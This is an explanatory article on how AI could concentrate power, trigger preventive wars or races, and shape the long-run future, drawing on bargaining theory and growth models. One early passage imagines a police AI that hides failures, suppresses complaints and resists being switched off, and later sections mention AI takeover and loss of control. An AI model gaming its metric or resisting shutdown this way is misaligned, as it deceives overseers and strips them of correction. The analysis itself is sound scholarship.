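# How AI-driven concentration of power and failures of coordination could cause conflict and shape the long-run future

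## How are AI, power, conflict and the long-run future connected?

Artificial intelligence could change how much power states, companies and individuals have over one another, and could do so faster than laws, treaties and armies usually adjust. Researchers in a field that grew in the 2010s, mostly under the name of AI governance, study whether this could lead rivals to cut corners on safety or go to war, whether a small group could take control of a country or the world, and whether the result could last for centuries. Much of this work concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so it relies more on argument and historical analogy than on measurement.

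### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, such as writing, planning and programming. A chess program that beats every human player is not AGI, but a single system that could do the work of a good accountant, lawyer and engineer would come close. Definitions differ in how capable the system must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for a system that equals the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. For questions about power, the exact threshold probably matters less than whether the system can replace skilled workers in large numbers.

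Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, which is a separate question from whose goals it should pursue. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives the example of a police force that hands its decisions to AI trained to minimise reported crime. At first, reported crime falls because the police work improves. But the system can also lower reported crime by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, and a capable enough system would do both. It would have a reason to resist being switched off, because reported crime would then rise.

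Power is concentrated when a few people, companies or states gain control that others can no longer check. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 soldiers, and Spain came to rule most of the empire, helped by better weapons, disease and local allies. Power today is uneven but fairly spread out. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

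A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for all parties than one they could have reached by acting together. For example, fishing crews that are neither malicious nor stupid can still overfish, because each gains by catching as much as it can this season. The stock then collapses, and every crew ends up poorer than it would have been under a shared limit.

The long-run trajectory is the course of civilisation over centuries or longer, including who holds power and which values guide it. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, where, on their account, the country largely gave up firearms and a social order dominated by samurai lasted for more than 200 years. After 1853, the threat of Western colonisation forced Japan to take up guns again, along with other Western customs that its elite had not wanted. So a political order can outlive its founders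 by many generations and still fall to outside competition, which a government that ruled the whole world would not face.

### From a shift in power to a lasting outcome

Imagine two rival states, A and B. Each has a leading AI company, and A's is about three months ahead. Neither government wants a war, and neither trusts the other. The two states resemble the United States and China, but the example leaves out the allies, the many competing firms and the domestic politics that complicate the real case.

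The chain of events starts when AI shifts power between them. Large undertakings have always needed large workforces. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. If Company A's systems can do such work, A can design weapons, run factories and break into computer networks on a scale that its population would never have allowed. Its lead might also grow. Once AI systems can do AI research, they can improve their successors, which can improve theirs in turn. Researchers call the rapid progress that could result an intelligence explosion, and it might make a three-month lead a large advantage.

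The shift makes bargains hard to keep. Suppose both governments would rather share the gains than fight over them. A offers B a fixed share of the new wealth and promises never to turn its systems against B, and in return B leaves A's data centres alone. But in two years A may be strong enough to ignore its promise, and B can foresee that. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer can fail because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

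Without a deal, B can race by pouring money into its own company and dropping precautions that slow it down. It can also fight, by sabotaging or bombing A's data centres while it still has the means. And in either country, the government can centralise control by taking over the AI industry in the name of national security. 80,000 Hours illustrates this last path with an invented story. An American company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029, and Chinese competitors follow within months. Fearing that China will overtake it, the US government puts all American AI development under a classified council. Apex secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president later tries to block a merger that would strengthen Apex, the council produces economic models predicting that China would pull ahead, and the attempt fails. In the story,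 fear of a foreign rival justifies handing power to a few people at home without a war, and by 2035 those few could dictate terms to other nations as well.

The winners and the institutions they build may then persist. Past rulers were limited by ageing, succession disputes and officials who could desert them. AI could weaken some of these limits. Clarke and Whittlestone observe that a regime could use AI to find and suppress opponents, and that people can program AI systems to pursue the same goals reliably over long periods, which is hard to ensure with human successors.

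Every step here is conditional, and the whole sequence can be no more likely than its least likely step. Power might stay dispersed. 80,000 Hours allows that an intelligence explosion might never come, or might end soon enough for laggards to catch up. AI might also make agreements easier to reach. Clarke and Whittlestone list better machine translation, systems that reward truthful disclosure, and new languages for writing binding commitments, though they add that few people have explored these uses in depth. Rivals have also cooperated over dangerous technology before. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The missile treaty lasted only 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

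The steps also don't have to come in this order. A faction inside A could seize power even if B did not exist, and a war over AI could start long before anyone has AGI.

Extreme concentration of power is a danger, but it has also been proposed as a remedy for coordination failures. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) worry about "catastrophic global coordination failures". One remedy they raise is to let some actor gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else, and use it to stabilise the world if necessary.

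### How alignment fits in

Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways a race to develop AI could weaken safety work. Developers may spend less on safety research, refuse delays for installing and testing ways to control their systems, or give up control methods that use a lot of computing power or make the product worse. In the two-state example, suppose Company A has a three-month lead and its safety team wants four months of tests. Running all the tests could mean finishing second.

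Self-driving cars provide a small, well-documented example of the same pressure. In early 2018, one of Uber's test vehicles killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash shows that a company can disable a working safeguard for competitive reasons, though one case is weak evidence about how states would behave with far more at stake.

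Alignment also affects how dangerous concentrated power is. If Company A's systems do exactly what their owners ask, the danger from misalignment is gone, but the danger that the owners misuse them may grow. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, and that aligned AGI would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. They think alignment methods that avoid this trade-off are possible in principle, but that many current methods plausibly increase the risk of misuse.

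Until now, anyone who wanted to rig an election or put down a protest needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, and had to persuade them that the plan was good or at least tolerable. Some refused, resigned or talked to journalists. An obedient AI workforce would remove the need to persuade anyone.

### Three kinds of harm

AI could lead to three kinds of bad outcome. The most familiar is direct destruction, in which people die in a war or from a weapon that AI helped someone build. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The third is a bad but stable political order, in which a few people hold power and nobody else can remove them. This can happen even if the AI works perfectly and the population is alive and well fed.

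Other writers make much the same distinctions. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list takeover by AI separately from takeover by whichever humans control it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, named "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" in an essay covered by Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*.

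Separating these harms matters because a remedy for one can do nothing for another, or make it worse. A treaty against attacks on data centres would not stop a coup. Better alignment lowers the risk of losing control of AI but, if Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right, could raise the risk of a lasting tyranny. One harm can also lead to another. A war between A and B might kill millions, push both armies to deploy AI they had barely tested, and leave the victor with no rival to restrain it. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such events existential risk factors, meaning that they may not destroy humanity's prospects themselves but make it more likely that something else will. War between great powers is the usual example.

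### Where the idea came from

Concern about lasting political harm is older than the current AI boom. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces the academic study of existential risk to a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's definition covered human extinction and any outcome that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, which would include an unending dystopia.

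In the 2010s, discussions of AI policy usually divided risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which people use a system for unethical ends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories describe only the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which comes from the incentives and circumstances in which people build and use AI. By their test, the cause of a danger is structural if the danger would stay about the same even if one person behaved better.

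A technology could contribute to war even when it works as designed and nobody misuses it. The European railway system of 1914 is a possible example. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a world war, though historians still dispute how much it mattered. AI could create a similar danger if it became so good at tracking hidden missiles and submarines that a nuclear-armed state, afraid of losing its deterrent, felt pressure to strike first in a crisis.

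Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked at how AI affects the environment in which states and companies compete, and how that environment affects AI. The Uber crash is an example of the second kind of influence. It also shows that the categories overlap, because the crash was both an accident and a product of incentives. Most real cases are probably mixtures, so the labels are more useful for suggesting what to look for than for sorting events.

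In 2022, Clarke and Whittlestone surveyed papers on AI's effects on society, looking for ways AI could cause or prevent a global catastrophe, cause or prevent human extinction, fix important features of the world in place for an extremely long time, or otherwise change how good the far future is. By "far future" they meant everything from roughly 100 years after a decision onwards. The effects they found fell into five areas: scientific progress, cooperation and conflict, power and inequality, the ways societies form beliefs and solve problems, and the values that steer humanity's future. They did not estimate how likely any of these effects is. The chain described above links the areas of conflict, power and values. In the same year, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that parts of this chain do not require AGI, since mere belief in an AI arms race could discourage safety precautions and international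 cooperation.

More recent overviews have kept the vocabulary but often set these questions aside. Shah and colleagues divide risk into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, then leave structural risks out of their plan because an AI developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions. They define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent. Read literally, this definition omits a developer who uses its own obedient system to seize power, although they say their four areas are not exhaustive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses labour markets and human autonomy under the category of systemic risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers from Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge, also uses "structural", mainly for slow effects on areas such as employment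 and education. It calls military AI an important part of the subject but does not cover it.

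## Why do rivals fight when a bargain would cost them less?

War kills people and destroys property that the winner would have liked to keep. If two governments could foresee how a war between them would end, both would do better to agree on that result without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why wars happen anyway by treating them as failures of bargaining, and writers on AI and conflict still rely on this theory.

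### The deal both sides should prefer

Suppose two players can split $100 if they agree on the shares. Either can instead force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Each player gets $30 on average from fighting (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning applies to states. If state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and war would cost them cA and cB as shares of the prize, then both prefer peace under any division that gives A between p − cA and p + cB. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists even when the sides are very unequal. A player with a 90 per cent chance of winning the $100 would insist on at least $70, and the other should accept, since fighting would cost it $20 and win it only $10 on average.

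Hatred, greed and high stakes therefore don't explain a war by themselves, because a rival could still satisfy a greedy state and lose less than it would by fighting. This result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their country's survival (Fearon names Hitler as a possible exception) and that the two sides can divide the prize finely. Where both assumptions hold, an explanation of a war has to identify what stopped the two sides from finding or keeping a deal. Fearon considered three candidates: secrets that each side has reason to lie about, promises that one side would later break, and prizes that nobody can divide.

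### Secrets and bluffs

If both players in the $100 game feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can give both of them that much. But a rational leader should become less confident on meeting an equally confident opponent, because the opponent may know something the leader doesn't. The two could share what they know, agree on the likely result of a war and divide the prize accordingly.

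Rivals can end up fighting because they disagree about who would win, and they can't easily settle that by talking because each would gain from lying. A weak state gets better terms if it looks strong, and a strong state may hide its strength because a surprised enemy is easier to beat. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its untested army had improved. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and revealing the war plan to support them would have helped Russia defeat it. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

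Governments can also misjudge how willing an opponent is to fight. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The German government already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" whether or not Russia meant to fight, so the warning had little effect. To be believed, a government has to do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and that can itself bring war closer.

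AI could make these problems worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A government could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. The rival would face Japan's problem, since it could prove its advantage only by revealing the break-in, and the government would then fix the weakness.

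But the same paper suggests that AGI could also supply better information, help monitor arms control and make fewer errors of judgement than people. This would probably help most when two governments have the same facts but draw different conclusions because the situation is complicated. It would help less when one side is hiding facts, unless AI also made them harder to hide, for example by searching satellite images for new military sites.

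Better information doesn't always bring peace. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about Hitler's aims, because it had concluded that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him. Similarly, of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. By then the fighters usually knew a good deal about each other's strength and resolve, so something other than ignorance must have kept many of them fighting.

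### Promises that a stronger rival would break

In the example of the two rival states, A's lead in AI will soon make it much stronger than B. B might attack now even if it is sure A will never invade, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once A is stronger. Fearon interprets the 1991 Gulf War this way. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled much of the region's oil could have driven a harder bargain. This motive may be common. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, an attack by a side that expected to be weaker later.

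A two-period example, simplified from the models of Fearon and Powell, shows when this fear leads to war. The prize is worth 1 today and F over the whole future. B would win a war with probability p₁ if it fought now and p₂ if it fought later. Fighting would reduce B's payoff by k₁ now or k₂ later, and the winner would keep the prize from then on.

If B fights today, it can expect p₁(1 + F) − k₁. If it keeps the peace, A can hand over at most the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. A may promise more for later, but by then it will concede only what B could get by fighting, which is p₂F − k₂. The best peace that B can count on is therefore worth 1 + p₂F − k₂. B does better by attacking when

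(p₁ − p₂)F > (1 − p₁) + (k₁ − k₂).

The left side is the fall in B's chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the future. The right side is what B gains by waiting, which is the part of today's prize that it would not expect to win by fighting, plus any extra cost of fighting now instead of later. In all four cases in the table, B's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

| Value of the future (F) | Cost of war to B (now; later) | War now is worth | Best credible peace is worth | Result |
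|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1; 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Peace |
| 10 | 0.1; 0.1 | 6.5 | 2.9 | War |
| 10 | 5; 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | Peace |
| 100 | 5; 0.1 | 55.6 | 20.9 | War |

When F is 10 and war does little damage, B expects 6.5 from fighting, out of a total prize of 11, and A expects 4.3 if it suffers the same damage. A treaty that gave B 6.6 and A 4.4 would leave both better off than war would. But A can hand over only 1 today, and B has no reason to believe that A will hand over the rest.

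F is larger when the prize lasts longer and when governments care more about the future. If a prize yields 1 every year for ever, and a government values each year's benefits at 99 per cent of the previous year's, F is 99. Someone who believes that the winner of an AI race could rule for centuries might set F at 99 or higher. If F is 100 and costs are equal, B would attack if its chance of winning were about to fall from 60 per cent to 59 per cent.

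The threat of nuclear retaliation raises k₁. In the third case, B would lose five times the value of today's prize by attacking, so it accepts peace on poor terms. The formula depends on the difference between k₁ and k₂, because if war would be just as terrible later, B's threat to fight later is also weaker and A can offer it less. But A can't offer less than nothing, so the formula stops applying once k₂ exceeds p₂F. With F at 10, a cost above 5.6 in both periods is enough to keep the peace.

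The last case, in which a much larger future brings war back despite the nuclear cost, holds that cost fixed as the prize grows. But a nuclear war would probably ruin much of the prize as well. Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fixed share, d, of everything at stake, and that the declining side gets the best terms the rising side could credibly offer later. If both states are very patient, war follows only when the fall in the declining side's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, exceeds d. If that chance falls by 40 percentage points, fighting would have to destroy less than about 29 per cent of the prize for war to follow. A permanent prize therefore need not lead to war if the war would also do permanent damage.

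Rapid shifts in power are also harder to bargain over than slow ones. If B's chances fell by 40 points over 40 years, A could compensate B with a small concession each year. Powell finds that bargaining fails when more power shifts in a single period than the two sides save by not fighting. An intelligence explosion could compress decades of change into months, leaving little time for gradual concessions. It could also weaken promises made beforehand, since a penalty that looks large today might be trivial after very rapid growth, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) observes. However, rivals may doubt that such a shift is coming, and *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) judges war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms.

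A large advantage to striking first can have the same effect. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first. Suppose each side would win 65 per cent of the time if it attacked and 35 per cent if the other did. No division of the prize would be safe from attack if war destroyed a fifth of it, but some divisions would be safe if war destroyed a quarter.

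Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have caused many wars on their own. Leaders in 1914 who believed strongly in striking first had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. A first-strike advantage more plausibly shrinks the range of safe bargains and makes other problems harder to solve. AI-enabled cyberattacks could create such an advantage if they disabled an opponent's forces before those forces could respond, although Rendall and colleagues note that Fearon expects countermeasures to frustrate many attempts to disarm a nuclear rival.

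Concessions can also change the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they feared he would use them to press for more. If B demanded a share of A's most advanced chips in exchange for peace, handing them over would help B catch up. Powell shows that two sides can keep trading such concessions as long as each one shifts power only a little. If a few more chips could let B start an intelligence explosion, even a small transfer would risk a large shift in power.

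AI might also make promises easier to keep. Better monitoring could expose a violation while the other side still had time to respond, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might let countries make binding commitments. If governments could trust AI systems to negotiate for them, those systems might find deals that people would miss. A rising state may even have a selfish reason to limit its own strength or share the sources of it, since this could save it from attack. European powers once did something similar when they let rivals match their territorial gains.

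### When the shift in power is hidden

In the two-period example, the shift comes whatever anyone does. Debs and Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, fast shifts come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. Suppose A is considering a programme that would make it dominant. If B can see everything A does, it can threaten to attack before A finishes. A knows this and doesn't start, so in their model perfect transparency brings peace.

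If B can't see the programme, A may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result only once it is finished. B knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, so it may attack a rival that has built nothing. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a plausible example. The United States justified it largely by claiming that Iraq had weapons programmes, but inspectors later found no stockpiles.

B can see only part of A's AI programme. A large data centre shows up on satellite images and uses a great deal of electricity, but B can't tell from either what the company is training there or whether it has found a better algorithm. Companies also build data centres for ordinary commercial reasons, so B can't treat a new one as proof of a military plan. Better monitoring would help directly, since the danger comes from what B can't see. But transparency prevents war in this model only because A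 believes B's threat to attack. If A thinks fear of nuclear retaliation would stop B from attacking, it may build openly.

### Prizes that nobody can share

Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war but thinks the problem is rare, because states can add money to a deal, trade one issue for another or share something over time. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and probably nobody considered having the two candidates take turns. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without fighting.

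Powell treats indivisibility as a kind of commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. Fighting over something indivisible is in effect a destructive lottery. The two sides could instead draw lots with the same odds and avoid the destruction, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

Winner-takes-all thinking about AI fits Powell's account well. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two states can share the wealth and medicines that AI produces, but they can't both dominate the world. If A and B drew lots for the right to build AGI first, the loser would have to hold back while the winner became too strong to challenge, and few governments would do that.

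Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI-driven growth might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. At the least, it would give states more to offer one another in return for concessions. More wealth would not settle who is in charge, but reliable monitoring could help by letting each state check that the other was respecting an arrangement for joint control. Forecasts that both trusted could help them agree on fair shares.

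### The security dilemma

In the two-period example, B knows exactly what A wants. Real governments are often unsure what their rivals want, and can be frightened by what a rival does to protect itself. Many ways of making one state safer make others less safe, which Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, calls the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built up its own fleet before the First World War, Britain saw a force that could open the way to invasion.

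Jervis compares the Stag Hunt with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, everyone does best by staying at their posts and catching the stag together, but if one hunter runs after a rabbit, the others lose the stag. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If A and B would both most like to develop AI slowly together, they are in a Stag Hunt, and each mainly needs assurance that the other will hold back. If each would most like to race ahead while the other waits, assurance is not enough, and they need some way to punish cheating.

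According to Jervis, fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated can risk waiting to see what its rival does. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country was safe enough to fall behind for a while, whereas supporters expected near-certain catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. A government that thinks the first AGI will bring a decisive strategic advantage is likely to reason like the supporters, even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone.

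Fearon objects that the security dilemma does not by itself explain war. Frightened states may buy more weapons, but both would still prefer a deal to a fight, so something else has to block the deal. The dilemma therefore explains arms races better than wars. An arms race can still create a sudden shift in power or leave each side unsure what the other intends, and either could block a deal.

Uncertainty about intentions can sometimes help prevent a war. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state that practises limited containment gives a hostile rising state less reason to fake friendliness. Friendly behaviour then becomes more believable, and the declining state can hold off from war even when the shift in power is large. In this model, a rational state starts a preventive war only if it knows that the rising state's goals conflict with its own.

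### Objections to the theory

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the standard account of preventive war does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The two-period example assumes that victory settles the dispute permanently. But if B bombed A's data centres, A would probably still have its engineers and could rebuild, and the two governments would soon face the same problem again. An attack that delays A by only a year or two is worth much less to B than the formula implies.

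Peace also has costs, which the example leaves out. States have to keep paying for the forces that deter an attack, and Powell shows that a state may prefer fighting one war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that an endless nuclear build-up might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship, and he wondered whether the country had a duty to start a war at the best moment. The United States never started such a war, but a long and expensive AI race could revive the argument for one.

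The theory also assumes that leaders reason well, and Fearon gives a reason to doubt this. A rational leader whose opponent refuses to back down should suspect that the opponent is stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader drawing this conclusion in an international crisis, and he thinks limited reasoning ability may turn out to explain more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty promotes peace when the evidence supports it, but that unjustified certainty can make war more likely. Leaders are most prone to unjustified certainty when they have no combat experience or when the officials who run diplomacy don't contribute to the estimates. AI could correct such errors, or it could produce precise-looking forecasts that busy officials trust too much.

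Leaders can also enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. In a model of domestic factions, Powell shows how this can block a deal even when the country as a whole would gain from it. Suppose a government controls 80 per cent of the country's resources while in office and would get 20 per cent if it lost power. It has a 40 per cent chance of staying in power if it makes peace and a 90 per cent chance if it wins a war. If it would win 60 per cent of the time and war would destroy a fifth of what the two states are disputing, the country should accept any deal that gives it more than 48 per cent. The government, however, would hold out for about 81 per cent, and the other state would concede at most 68 per cent, so they could not reach a deal.

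Even a government that fits the theory may not fight when the theory suggests it would. States always have secrets and always lack a world government to enforce their promises, so neither fact can explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't, as Fearon concedes. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is much like explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, analysts can use the theory to judge whether a fast shift in AI power is more dangerous than a slow one, but not to predict which crisis will become a war.

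## How much power could AI shift, and how fast?

Large, sudden shifts in power are the hardest to bargain over, so the danger of war depends on how large a shift AI could cause and how quickly. AI could shift power by speeding up AI research, by making one economy grow faster than the rest, or by giving one army better weapons and plans. These routes overlap, since better AI could run more factories, which could build more weapons. But they rest on different assumptions, and most measurements so far concern AI research.

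### Faster AI research

The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Once a company's systems could do that research as well as experts, it could run many copies of them on the computers it already has. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run enough copies to do the daily work of 20 million researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and the estimate divides this by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models used in one set of tests on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

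These AI researchers would look for better algorithms, data and training methods. Each improvement would make the systems smarter or cheaper to run, which would be like adding more researchers, so the next improvement could come sooner. A company can use better software almost at once, but better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues therefore ask whether software alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

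The answer depends partly on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Economists describe this with r, roughly the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1, continues at the same pace if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Ho and Whitfill, whose figures Chan and colleagues use, estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9.

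In the model, software quality A grows at a proportional rate of cA^(λ − β), where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Historical data give averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

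This calculation is fragile. In two of the three research areas, the 90 per cent range for r extends below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. But the estimates could instead be too low, since most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. The equation must fail at some point, because it implies that infinitely many further doublings would finish by about month 19. Nobody knows whether it would fail before or after progress became ten times faster.

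Other bottlenecks could stop the process earlier. If the experiments researchers use to test ideas must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. Large training runs can take three months or more, and even a workforce of millions would have to wait for them. Some tasks may also remain hard to automate. Chan and colleagues think AI could overcome these obstacles, but they call the evidence on computing power mixed and have no direct evidence on how much waiting for training runs would matter.

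### Why a small lead can grow

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that is 10 per cent larger today will still be 10 per cent larger in a century. If growth accelerates, the leader's relative advantage can increase. Suppose the leader's output after t years is 1/(10 − t) and the follower's is 1/(11 − t). Each economy's yearly growth rate then equals its level of output, so the larger economy grows faster.

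| Years (t) | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Ratio under equal exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 11 | 1.1 |

The follower is always exactly one year behind, but the ratio rises because each year contains more growth than the last. Similarly, state A's three-month lead over state B could become far more valuable without getting longer. The gap looks harmless for most of the decade, and B would have little time to react once it began to widen. Output in the example with the one-year lag becomes infinite in year 10, so the example can only describe a period of acceleration that ends sooner.

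### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson applies the same kind of equation to national economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AGI and robots could do nearly all work, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would raise output further. Growth would then accelerate, and the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output. It could thereby gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

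Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if everyone gained the technology at once, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks an AI leader could reach that share. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar gain would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

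No country makes everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, American firms would have to rediscover how to build the machines that make advanced chips. But if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of world output would keep its share. If its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years. It could also demand better terms by threatening to stop trading.

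Davidson takes copying more seriously, because followers can imitate technology that the leader had to discover. This helped Japan and China catch up in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. AI also needs factories, raw materials and manual labor, most of which are outside the United States. American AI systems might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make.

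Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it makes a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. In the most likely version, an American-led bloc extends existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Chip controls matter here because a spy can copy a model but not a data centre. On the workforce estimate above, the number of AI researchers a country can run is proportional to its computing power. If B stole A's best model but had a tenth of A's computing power, it could run a tenth as many copies. But controls can't stop B from learning to make its own chips, and Davidson expects China to benefit from the innovations of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as it learns.

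Espionage might also become harder. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human will know the important secrets, so there will be nobody to bribe or recruit. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. This assumes that the AI systems won't leak the secrets themselves, which depends partly on alignment.

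A company would find it harder than a country to overtake the rest of the world. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, and Davidson considers a company with $1 trillion and a nine-month monopoly on the best AI. To overtake everyone else in that time, the company would have to double its factories and robots every month. Davidson originally thought this unlikely, expecting a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. He later judged it more plausible because an intelligence explosion might by then have produced systems well beyond AGI.

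Past growth suggests something slower. As Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out, American growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for more than a century, through the arrival of electricity, modern chemistry and computers. But none of those could replace workers in general, so the comparison may not hold for AGI. A growth model from RAND, an American research organisation, falls between the extremes, with the economy growing 3.8 percentage points faster if it embraces AI agents. After 20 years, it would be roughly twice as large as it would otherwise have been. This would be a large shift in power, but other states would have years to respond.

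Power can become less balanced even when a technology spreads slowly. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, even though Mali eventually benefited from industrial technology. If AI spreads quickly within the country that develops it and slowly elsewhere, that country could gain a great deal before others catch up.

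### Would better AI win wars?

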